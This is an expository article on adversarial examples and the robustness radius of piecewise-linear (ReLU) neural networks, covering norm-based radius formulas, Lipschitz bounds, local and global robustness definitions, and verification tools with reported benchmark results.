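# Adversarial examples and the robustness radius of piecewise-linear neural networks

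## What an adversarial example is, and how a radius measures robustness

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph or "spam" to an email. An adversarial example is an input that lies within a small, stated distance of a correctly labeled input but that the classifier labels differently. Such inputs rarely turn up by accident, but a deliberate search almost always finds them for neural networks trained in the ordinary way. The robustness radius of an input is the distance from it to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently, so any change smaller than the radius leaves the label the same.

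Most classifiers in this literature take an input x, which is a list of n numbers (for a greyscale photograph, the brightness of each pixel), and compute one score per class. The label, F(x), is the class with the largest score. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used throughout the subject, each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so n is 784, and there are ten scores, one per digit. The margin over a rival class is the predicted class's score minus the rival's. The label changes where the smallest margin reaches zero, and these points form the decision boundary.

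### How researchers found adversarial examples

In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the subject to spam filtering in 2004. Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get a spam message past a linear filter while keeping it readable. A linear filter adds up a weight for each word, so the spammer starts with the words that have the largest weights. For some years, many believed that nonlinear classifiers would resist such attacks better.

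Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked linear and nonlinear classifiers with one method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. They followed the gradient of the classifier's score, the direction in which the score changes fastest, and stayed within a fixed distance of the starting input. On MNIST, they turned a "3" into an image that the classifier labelled "7" with a total change of at most 5,000 grey levels, an average of fewer than seven levels out of 255 per pixel. They also attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker can easily add keywords but can hardly remove any. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear detector.

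Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what deep networks had learned, and gave it its name. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes were almost invisible. They altered a series of photographs that AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had labelled correctly, and the network then labelled every one of them "ostrich".

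Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes of the same size. For a small network trained on MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues found changes with a typical size of 0.063 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) that reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet the network still labeled about half of them correctly. The directions that cause errors are rare, but a search that uses the network can find them. The same changes can also fool other networks. When the researchers enlarged the changes to about 0.1 per pixel, examples built against one network fooled a network trained on entirely different images of digits 43% of the time. Noise of that size caused errors less than 3% of the time.

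Researchers still dispute who deserves credit for discovering adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) attributes the first empirical observation to Szegedy and colleagues, while Biggio and Roli call dating the field from 2014 its primary misconception. The two positions are compatible because evasion of classifiers was already well known, and the new finding was that state-of-the-art image networks failed on changes too small to see.

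The best-known illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moved each pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007. That is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image after the conversion that their network, GoogLeNet, applies to its inputs. GoogLeNet classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered photograph, which looks the same to a person, as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the pattern of changes alone, which looks like coloured static, as "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

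### Norms, balls and the robustness radius

We need a way to measure how small a change is. Let v be the change and x + v the new input. The l_1 norm of v is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. The l_2 norm is the ordinary length of v, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l_infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. For v = (0.3, −0.4), the three norms are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. All three are l_p norms, where ‖v‖_p is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes, and l_infinity is the limit as p grows.

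The ball of radius r around x is the set of all inputs within distance r of x in the chosen norm. In the plane an l_2 ball is a disc, an l_infinity ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, and an l_1 ball is a square standing on one corner. The robustness radius is then

rho(x) = inf { ‖x' − x‖_p : F(x') ≠ F(x) },

where "inf" means the greatest lower bound of these distances. (A plain minimum may not exist, because the label may change only just past the decision boundary and not on it.) If r is smaller than rho(x), the label is constant on the whole ball of radius r. If r is larger, the ball contains a point with another label. The quantity goes by several names: Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, call it pointwise robustness, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls it the local robust radius. It belongs to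 one input, unlike global robustness, which is a condition on every pair of nearby inputs in a domain.

A claim that a network is robust at an image must specify the norm and the radius r. On MNIST, the l_infinity ball of radius 0.1 around an image contains images in which all 784 pixels have changed by 0.1, which puts them at an l_2 distance of 2.8 and an l_1 distance of 78.4 from the original. The l_2 ball of radius 1 excludes those images but contains one in which a single pixel has gone from black to white, and that image is far outside the l_infinity ball. A guarantee for one of these balls therefore does not cover all of the other. The norm also affects how the changes look. Biggio and Roli describe l_2 and l_infinity attacks as a faint blurring spread over all pixels, and l_1 attacks as a few strongly altered pixels, like salt-and-pepper noise.

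The choice of norm depends on which changes to the input are a concern. For the PDF detectors, Biggio and colleagues counted added keywords, which is an l_1 distance and a fair proxy for the attacker's effort. For photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues argued from the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond when every pixel changes by less than that. This argument supports an l_infinity ball with a very small r, but the much larger radii common in MNIST experiments need a separate judgement that the digit is still the same.

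A pixel cannot be darker than black, so many authors restrict the search for adversarial examples to valid images. This restriction can increase the radius but never decrease it.

### The same label and the correct label

Let x' be the changed input, and let c(x) be the true label of x. The definition of rho(x) compares the classifier's label at x' with its label at x, without using the true label of either. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) separated three conditions that authors had used more or less interchangeably.

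- Prediction change: F(x') differs from F(x).
- Corrupted instance: F(x') differs from c(x), the true label of the original.
- Error region: F(x') differs from c(x'), the true label of the changed input.

Only the third definition guarantees that the classifier is wrong about x'. A perfect classifier, which gives every input its true label, has no error region and therefore no adversarial examples under this definition. It still has many under the first two, because an input close to a real boundary between classes has neighbours that correctly get a different label.

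Diochnos and colleagues point out that the three conditions agree if the classifier is right about x and the true label doesn't change anywhere in the ball. The first assumption is easy to check on a labelled test set, and should be checked because a misclassified input can also have a large radius. The second is harder to check. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that the error-region condition is typically impossible to measure, since nobody has true labels for the changed inputs. In practice, researchers choose r small enough that the second assumption looks safe and then use the prediction-change condition.

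That choice can be wrong because the ball may contain images from another class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reversed the usual attack on MNIST classifiers by changing the digit an image depicts while keeping the model's label the same. Against models trained to resist small changes, including some with proven guarantees, the attack could reduce true accuracy to the level of random guessing. The guarantees were mathematically sound, but they covered balls that contained images of other digits, which the models should have labeled differently. A larger radius is therefore an improvement only if the ball stays inside the true class.

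### The radius of a linear classifier

The radius of a linear classifier can be calculated exactly, and nearly everything later in the subject builds on this case. For two classes, let g(x) = w·x + b be the difference between their scores, where w is a list of weights and w·x is the sum of the products w_i x_i. The sign of g(x) determines the label. Suppose g(x) is positive, so that it is the margin.

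A change v turns the margin into g(x) + w·v. To reach the decision boundary, v must therefore satisfy w·v = −g(x). Hölder's inequality limits how large w·v can be for a change of a given size:

|w·v| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖v‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm l_q is the dual norm of l_p. The l_2 norm is its own dual, and l_1 and l_infinity are dual to each other. Putting the two facts together, any change that reaches the boundary has ‖v‖_p ≥ g(x)/‖w‖_q. For every w there is also a direction in which Hölder's inequality holds with equality, so some change of exactly this size does reach the boundary, and the slightest further step crosses it. Hence

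rho(x) = g(x) / ‖w‖_q,

the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights.

For example, g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 − 5 has weights (3, 4), and its margin at the point (2, 1) is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of the weights | Radius | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_2 | l_2: √(9 + 16) = 5 | 1 | (1.4, 0.2) |
| l_infinity | l_1: 3 + 4 = 7 | 5/7 | (9/7, 2/7) |
| l_1 | l_infinity: max(3, 4) = 4 | 5/4 | (2, −1/4) |

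The last column shows the most efficient change in each norm. Under l_2, the change is parallel to the weight vector. Under l_infinity, both coordinates move by the same amount, each in the harmful direction. Under l_1, only the coordinate with the largest weight changes, which is the strategy the spammers used with words. If negative coordinates were invalid, as they are for pixels, the point (2, −1/4) would not be allowed. The l_1 radius would then rise from 5/4 to 4/3, because x_2 could fall only by 1, to zero, and x_1 would have to change by the remaining 1/3.

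With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) gives the general formula, which divides the margin over each rival by the dual norm of the difference between the predicted class's weights and the rival's, then takes the smallest result. The nearest rival may not have the second-highest score. For example, a class that trails by 2 with a weight difference of norm 1 is at distance 2, while a class that trails by 3 with a weight difference of norm 6 is at distance 1/2.

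The formula also shows why high dimension makes a model less robust. Under l_infinity the denominator is the l_1 norm of the weights, which is n times their average size, so the radius shrinks as n grows unless the margin grows too. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this effect, in which many changes, each too small to notice, all push the score the same way. They checked it on logistic regression, a linear model, trained to tell the 3s of MNIST from the 7s. The model got 1.6% of the digits wrong. When they changed every pixel by 0.25 in the direction of the matching weight's sign, the error rate was 99%, so nearly all the digits that the model had labelled correctly lay within 0.25 of its boundary. The explanation follows from arithmetic for a linear model, but it was a hypothesis that deep networks fail for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues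 themselves noted that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can at least represent a function that stays constant near the training points and still tells them apart.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and failed attacks

For a deep network there is no such formula for the whole input space, so researchers bound rho(x) from above and below. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because the radius is at most the distance from x to any point x' with a different label. In the example above, the point (1, 0) has g = −2 and lies at an l_2 distance of √2 from (2, 1), so the radius is at most √2 ≈ 1.41. The true radius is 1, and a better attack would give a bound closer to it.

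A proof that every point in the ball of radius r around x has the same label as x makes r a lower bound on rho(x), whatever attacks anyone invents later. This proven value is called a certified radius. It may be far below the true radius, so a small certified radius is not evidence that the network is fragile. If an attack succeeds at distance 0.9 and a proof covers radius 0.6, the true radius is between 0.6 and 0.9.

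A failed attack gives no bound on the robustness radius, because the search may have missed the nearest adversarial example. In the early PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, for example, neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the other classifiers. The networks' scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards known harmless files, the attack evaded the networks more often.

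In a 2013 report quoted by Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov said that the most aggressive attack they could conceive against their own PDF detector worked on only 0.025% of malicious files. They attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. But they later used the gradient method and found that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable.

Biggio and Roli caution that a real attacker has no special interest in the smallest possible change, which is what the radius measures. Given a budget, the attacker will usually prefer the most confident error that the budget allows. They therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the size of the permitted change. I think the two views are more compatible than their wording suggests, since an attacker with budget r can succeed only if r is at least rho(x).

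With a perfect attack, the height of the curve at r would be the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose radius is larger than r.

### Lipschitz constants and ReLU networks

The simplest lower bound for a nonlinear classifier uses a limit on how fast its margin can change. A function m has Lipschitz constant L if |m(x') − m(x)| ≤ L ‖x' − x‖ for all x and x'. If m is the margin over a rival class and m(x) is positive, then

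m(x') ≥ m(x) − L ‖x' − x‖ > 0 whenever ‖x' − x‖ < m(x)/L,

so that rival cannot overtake the predicted class within distance m(x)/L. With several rivals, the smallest of these ratios is a lower bound on rho(x). For a linear classifier the best possible L is ‖w‖_q, and the bound equals the exact radius.

For deep networks the bound tends to be very loose. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet and noted that the product of these constants bounds the whole network's. Their figures for the eight layers with trained weights range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000. With that constant, a margin of 10 guarantees an l_2 radius of only about 0.00001. They stressed that a large bound doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough one rules them out. The product assumes that every layer stretches the same change by its maximum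 amount, which need not happen at any input.

A tighter analysis has to use the structure of the network. The most common kind combines linear layers with rectified linear units, or ReLUs. The function ReLU(t) = max(0, t) outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, and on each region every score is a linear function plus a constant. For a point inside a region, the formula for the linear classifier therefore gives the exact distance to the boundary that the region's linear function would have if it applied everywhere.

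## Local robustness around one input and global robustness over all inputs

A classifier F is locally robust at an input x, for a radius r, if

F(x') = F(x) for every x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ r.

Here x is fixed and only x' varies, so the condition concerns a single ball. It holds whenever the robustness radius rho(x) exceeds r.

To judge a whole network, researchers repeat the check on a test set. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and that a verifier, a program that searches for robustness proofs, has proved locally robust. Given enough time, a complete verifier settles every query, so certified accuracy equals the true share of inputs that are both correctly labeled and robust. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" for a robust input, so its certified accuracy is only a lower bound on that share. *Cascading Robustness Verification*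 (2026) notes that nobody can observe how many robust inputs such a verifier has missed.

Attacks give an upper bound on the share of test images that a network classifies both correctly and robustly. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, trained an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 62.8% at an l_2 radius of 1.58. Under attack at the same radius, the network labelled 81.9% of the test images correctly, so the true share lies between 62.8% and 81.9%.

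### What a test-set average leaves open

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) object in *Beyond Robustness* that the average depends on which inputs are in the test set. They construct a two-dimensional example in which the same decision tree is robust on 70% of one test set and 40% of another, although the two sets lie close together and represent the same distribution.

A gap of that size is very unlikely with a large random test set. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of robust inputs among 10,000 independent draws is within 1.4 percentage points of the share in the whole distribution, with at least 95% probability. Certified accuracy is therefore a good estimate of how often a new input from the same source will be robust. It doesn't identify which inputs will be robust, though, and the estimate fails if the inputs come from another source or an attacker picks the starting image.

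Calzavara and colleagues propose a remedy called resilience. It requires the label to be constant on the ball around x and on the balls around all inputs in a small neighbourhood of x. If that neighbourhood is a ball of radius s in the same norm, resilience equals local robustness at x with the larger radius r + s. Resilience still covers only the regions around the test inputs.

It is also impossible to cover the input space with local proofs. An l_infinity ball of radius 0.1 is a cube with sides of length 0.2, so filling the space of MNIST images takes at least 5^784 balls, or about 10^548. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes verifying the balls around similar inputs as a group, which helps with a test set but not with this many balls. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, give the impossibility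 of covering the input space as a reason to look for a property of the whole network.

### Why the obvious global definition fails

The obvious global property lets both inputs vary:

F(x') = F(x) for all x and x' in the domain with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ r.

If the domain is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece, no classifier that uses at least two labels can satisfy this definition for any r above 0. Suppose inputs a and b have different labels and the straight line between them lies in the domain. If we divide the line into N equal steps, with N larger than ‖b − a‖/r, each step is shorter than r. Since a and b have different labels, the two ends of at least one step must also have different labels. Those ends are less than r apart, which contradicts the definition.

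If the domain is connected but has no such straight line, a sequence of short steps between inputs works instead. The inputs reachable from a in steps shorter than r form a set that is both open and closed in the domain. Since the domain is connected, this set contains every input, including b.

Any two MNIST images, for example, are at most 1 apart in the l_infinity norm. Moving from a "3" to a "7" in eleven equal steps therefore changes each pixel by at most 1/11, or about 0.09, per step. At least one of the eleven steps changes the label, so the network is not globally robust at r = 0.1.

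The argument doesn't depend on any facts about neural networks, and it applies even to a classifier that is always right. It also doesn't show that failures are common, because they may all lie in a thin layer around the decision boundary. Researchers have repaired the definition in four ways.

### Requiring robustness only where the classifier is confident

Let m(x) be the margin of the predicted class over its closest rival. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call a classifier δ-globally robust if

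m(x) ≥ δ implies F(x') = F(x), for all x and x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ r.

Inputs near the boundary have small margins, so the condition does not apply to them. The definition covers one predicted class at a time and allows changes other than those in a ball, such as brightening the image or adding a black patch. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen look for the smallest δ for which the property holds.

Some δ always works, because the condition holds vacuously once δ exceeds the network's largest margin. The value of δ is therefore informative only relative to the network's usual margins. For example, doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles every margin and the smallest δ that works, but leaves all labels and robustness radii unchanged.

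Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, measure confidence with the softmax function instead. Softmax turns the scores f_1, ..., f_k into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax_i = exp(f_i) / (exp(f_1) + ... + exp(f_k)).

The confidence conf(x) is the largest of these numbers. With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. The definition becomes

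conf(x) > τ implies F(x') = F(x), for all x and x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ r.

This condition is still strict, because it forbids a confident prediction from changing even to an uncertain one. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" with 95% confidence and a slightly altered copy "cat" with 60%. The network violates the definition for τ = 0.8, but if the system sends every prediction below 80% to a person, the second label does no harm. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a symmetric version, which requires the labels to match only if both conf(x) and conf(x') exceed τ.

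For r = 1.5, a classifier with a single input x and the scores x and 0 satisfies the symmetric property but not the original one. Its decision boundary is at 0, and its confidence exceeds 0.75 when x is above ln 3 ≈ 1.0986 or below −1.0986. Confident inputs with different labels are therefore at least 2.19 apart, so the symmetric property holds. The original property fails because the classifier is confident at 1.1 but gives the other label at −0.4, which is only 1.5 away.

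Either version leaves low-confidence inputs without a guarantee. A proof is also vacuous if no input in the domain reaches the confidence threshold τ. In their 2026 experiments, Athavale and colleagues looked for inputs above the threshold and found them for three of their four benchmarks, but not for ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

### Abstaining near the boundary

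Leino and colleagues add an extra label, ⊥, which the classifier gives when it abstains. A classifier is then globally robust at r if any two inputs within distance r of each other get the same label or at least one of them gets ⊥. The symmetric confidence property is the case where the classifier abstains whenever its confidence is τ or less.

To build such a classifier, Leino and colleagues use Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast each score can change. Let K_i be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the score f_i, and let j be the predicted class at x. Within distance r of x, the score f_j can fall by at most K_j r and a rival score f_i can rise by at most K_i r. No rival can overtake class j if

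f_j(x) > f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j) r for every rival i.

The classifier answers j if this holds and abstains otherwise. Suppose the top two scores are 5 and 3 and both constants are 2. For r = 0.4, the right-hand side is 3 + 4 × 0.4 = 4.6, so the classifier answers j. For r = 0.5, the right-hand side is 5, so the classifier abstains.

An answer at x gives a local guarantee, because it proves that the original network's label is constant on the ball around x. To get global robustness at r, Leino and colleagues run the test with radius r/2. If the classifier answers at two inputs that are at most r apart, their midpoint is within r/2 of each. The original network therefore gives all three points the same label, so the two answers agree.

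The same reasoning shows that two inputs with different labels that are both locally robust at radius r must be more than 2r apart. If the data contain images of different classes within 2r of each other, no classifier can be both correct and robust at radius r on all of them.

A classifier that always abstains is globally robust but useless, so the share of inputs on which a classifier abstains also matters. That share depends on how tight the Lipschitz bounds are. For an MNIST network with standard training, Leino and colleagues measured 96.9% accuracy under attack at an l_2 radius of 0.3, but the Lipschitz test certified 0.0% of the test images. When they included the test in training, certified accuracy rose to 95.7%.

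Leino and colleagues proved that for any finite set of points that a network's local Lipschitz constants can certify, there is another classifier that gives those points the same labels and certifies all of them with one global constant. This classifier's score grows linearly with distance from the decision boundary, so it is equally steep everywhere. A global constant therefore need not certify fewer points than constants fitted to each ball, though the theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a classifier.

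A classifier can abstain without relying on Lipschitz constants. Calzavara and colleagues point out that, given a computed set of inputs at which it is provably stable, the classifier can answer on that set and abstain elsewhere. Users can also run any local verifier at run time to decide whether the classifier should abstain, if they can wait for the result.

Every version of the guarantee is only as reliable as the code that computes it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found errors in the program that Leino and colleagues released. They trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. This leaves the network's function essentially unchanged, but led the program to compute far too small a Lipschitz constant. The program reported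 a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues constructed adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

A second error let the program certify, at any radius, an input whose scores were all equal, even though such an input lies on the decision boundary and has a robustness radius of zero. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that its certificates are correct. They also replaced power iteration, the original method for estimating how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, because it does not guarantee an upper bound.

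### Bounding the change in the output

A third definition drops the labels and limits how far a score can move:

|f_i(x) − f_i(x')| ≤ d for all x and x' in the domain with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ r.

The walk from a to b is compatible with this property, because a continuous score can change from one end to the other in many small steps. If f_i has Lipschitz constant L, the property holds with d = Lr. The property is a natural requirement for a controller, such as an adaptive cruise control, whose output is an action that should not change abruptly when the sensor readings barely change.

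Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that the property doesn't capture whether the label changes, which is what matters for a classifier. However, it does imply a guarantee for confident inputs. If no score can move by more than d, no margin can shrink by more than 2d, so every input whose margin exceeds 2d keeps its label. This threshold can be much higher than the smallest δ that works, because it allows for the top score falling by the full d while a rival rises by the full d.

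### Restricting the domain to likely inputs

The impossibility argument relies on a path through inputs that belong to no clear class, such as a blend of a "3" and a "7". If the domain excludes these inputs, it may split into pieces more than r apart, and a classifier can then be robust on all of it. However, such a domain is hard to describe.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, describe it with a probabilistic program, a model that generates new examples of a class by drawing random values for its parts and their relations. With D for the resulting distribution, they define the robustness risk as

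R is the probability of drawing an input x from the distribution D for which some x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ r violates the chosen condition, such as F(x') = F(x).

They estimate this number by sampling and aim to guarantee that the estimate is within a chosen error of R with high probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 samples are enough for an error of at most one percentage point with 99% confidence, and halving the error takes four times as many.

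For each sample, the method must still determine whether the ball contains a violation. Li and colleagues also sample points within the ball, and they count an input as robust if the share of violating points is at most a threshold t. For any t above zero, this is weaker than local robustness. Szegedy and colleagues showed in their noise experiments that the directions that cause errors are rare, so an input can pass even if an adversarial example is close by. Li and colleagues defend the relaxation by arguing that other defences, such as adding noise to the input, can deal with sufficiently rare violations. The result also depends on how closely the generated inputs resemble real ones.

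### Comparing two copies of the network

In a local query, x is a known input with a known label, and only x' is unknown. In a global query, both are unknown. Global robustness is a 2-safety property, because a counterexample is a pair of inputs and showing a violation takes two runs of the network. Verifiers check it by self-composition. They duplicate the network, feed x to one copy and x' to the other, constrain the two inputs to lie within distance r of each other, and search for a pair whose outputs violate the property.

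Duplicating the network can make exact solving much slower. An exact solver needs a yes-or-no variable for each unstable ReLU, meaning one that may be either on or off, and its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of these variables. If one copy has 20 unstable ReLUs, there are about a million combinations, while two copies have 40 unstable ReLUs and about a trillion combinations. A large domain can also make more ReLUs unstable, since one that is always on within a small ball may switch off elsewhere.

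The two copies have the same weights and nearly the same input, so a verifier can track the difference between paired neurons. Suppose a ReLU receives t in one copy and t' in the other, both between −1 and 1, with |t − t'| ≤ 0.1. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.1. Bounding each copy separately would show only that both outputs lie between 0 and 1, which allows a difference anywhere from −1 to 1. In the next linear layer, the biases cancel and the weights apply directly to the differences, so the verifier can carry a tight bound forward layer by layer.

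The 2026 method of Athavale and colleagues begins with an exact description of all allowed pairs. For inputs between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1, it writes

x = 0.5 + 0.45 e_1 + 0.05 e_2 and x' = 0.5 + 0.45 e_1 + 0.05 e_3,

where e_1, e_2 and e_3 range independently from −1 to 1. The shared term moves both inputs together, and the separate terms move them apart by up to 0.1. If the bounds turn out too loose, the method halves the range of one of the e's and checks both halves. Simply cutting the input range at 0.5 would be unsound, because a pair such as 0.48 and 0.52 would belong to neither half.

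Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, split the problem on the sign of t − t', the difference between the inputs to two paired ReLUs. The difference between their outputs lies between 0 and t − t' if t − t' is positive, and between t − t' and 0 if it is negative. Without the split, the verifier has to use a looser region that covers both cases. In a small example, splitting on an ordinary neuron left the bounds on the output difference at −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on a paired difference narrowed them to −0.067 and 0.15. But the sign of a difference does not determine whether either ReLU is on, so some looseness can remain after every split, and the method is incomplete.

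Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen keep an exact encoding of both copies and add the relations between them as constraints. If the change blackens one pixel, every first-layer neuron that doesn't receive that pixel has the same value in both copies, so the solver needs only one yes-or-no variable for that neuron instead of two. They also run an attack that searches for confident inputs whose labels the change can flip, which gives the solver a good starting point. Together, these additions made their verifier 78.6 times faster.

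### Verified networks and the cost of the proofs

The 2024 method of Athavale and colleagues handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs, and their 2026 tool, TwoSafe, handled up to 500. The table gives the lowest confidence threshold τ, among those tested from 0.6 to 0.99, at which TwoSafe proved each property within two hours. All inputs are normalised, and r is the largest change allowed to any one input.

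| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | r | τ, if x is confident | τ, if both are confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier (CERN) | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

The number of ReLUs alone doesn't determine how much computation a proof takes. The activity-recognition network, which labels sensor readings as walking, standing and so on, is the largest. But its developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, and TwoSafe needed no splits for any of its proofs. ACAS Xu has six hidden layers, and the proof at τ = 0.6 took 168,798 splits. The permitted changes are all small. Even r = 0.01 is only 1/200 of each sensor's range, and at that distance TwoSafe found a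 counterexample to the symmetric property for τ = 0.6.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested their verifier on image classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the change was a black patch, it found the exact smallest δ for a 540-neuron MNIST network in 72 seconds. Across all their experiments, each limited to three hours, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on δ was 1.9. The average gap for Marabou, a general-purpose verifier, was 154.7.

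Fukuda and colleagues tested the output-difference property on 817 problems, with time limits from 7 minutes to 2 hours. They first ran RaVeN, an earlier tool that tracks differences but does no splitting, and it solved 115. Their own tool, SABRE, then solved another 204. The remaining 498 problems (61%) went unsolved.

| Network | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
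| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 |

Splitting on ordinary neurons solved at most 98 additional problems in total. On CIFAR-10 it did better than SABRE, solving up to 31 to SABRE's 23. Most of that advantage came at the smallest input distance, 1/256, where ordinary splitting solved 16 problems and SABRE solved 5. At 2/256, the better of two ways of choosing ordinary neurons solved only one more problem than SABRE, 11 to 10, and at 3/256 SABRE solved 8 to ordinary splitting's 4. Fukuda and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 exception to that network's many unstable ReLUs, which they say limit the effect of each split when the differences are small.

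In these experiments, each "global" domain for the image networks is only a box around one seed image, in which no pixel differs from the seed by more than 12/256, or about 0.05. This box is smaller than the l_infinity ball of radius 0.1 that a local query on MNIST may cover. The proofs cover all pairs of images within the box, but not images outside it. For ACAS Xu, the domains come from the operating ranges in the original benchmark.

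Among larger image networks, only the abstaining classifiers have a guarantee over the whole input space. Their Lipschitz bounds are fixed after training, so each certificate takes little more computation than an ordinary prediction. Leino and colleagues certified the 10,000-image CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while an earlier method that analyzed each ball separately took 2,516 seconds.

### Meaningless inputs and unseen inputs

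Most points in the space of 784 pixel values look like static, and it doesn't matter if a digit classifier changes its label there. Global verification can therefore use computation on inputs that will never occur. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept that their property covers meaningless noise, but argue that meaningful images generally have no formal description and that a property of all inputs at least includes them.

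Including unrealistic inputs does no harm when a proof of global robustness succeeds, because the proof still covers the realistic ones. But when the proof fails or the smallest δ is high, the cause may be a single image of static that the network classifies with high confidence. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen searched for the highest confidence at which a change could still flip the label, and found values 9.2 times as high as those from sampling a dataset. The networks can thus fail at much higher confidence than the sampled images suggest, but the search could choose any pixel pattern, so the figure doesn't show that realistic images fail at that confidence.

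The objection matters less for a network like ACAS Xu, whose five inputs are physical quantities with known ranges. Almost any combination within those ranges could occur in flight, and a test set would cover few of them.

For images, a check at run time avoids much of the dispute. An abstaining classifier tests each input when it arrives, so nobody has to define the meaningful images in advance, and the input need not resemble anything in a test set. The check also works if an attacker has already altered the image. If the classifier answers after a test with radius r, the original network gives the same label to every input within r of the altered image. If the attacker changed the image by no more than r, those inputs include the unaltered image, so the change did not affect the label, although the label can still be wrong.

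## How ReLU networks divide the input space, and what that does to the radius

A ReLU network is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, on each of its flat-sided regions. If the decision boundary is closer to an input than the edge of its region is, the formula for a linear classifier gives the input's exact radius. Both distances can be calculated from the network's weights.

### From an activation pattern to an affine map

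Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the ReLU to the result. The neuron is on if the result before the ReLU is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which hidden neurons are on and which are off.

Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU just multiplies its sum by 1 (if on) or by 0 (if off). The network is then a chain of affine maps, and a chain of affine maps is itself affine. To write it out, let W_l and b_l be the weights and biases of layer l, and let D_l be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron in layer l that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The sums that enter layer l are V_l x + a_l, where

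V_1 = W_1 and a_1 = b_1,

V_(l+1) = W_(l+1) D_l V_l and a_(l+1) = W_(l+1) D_l a_l + b_(l+1).

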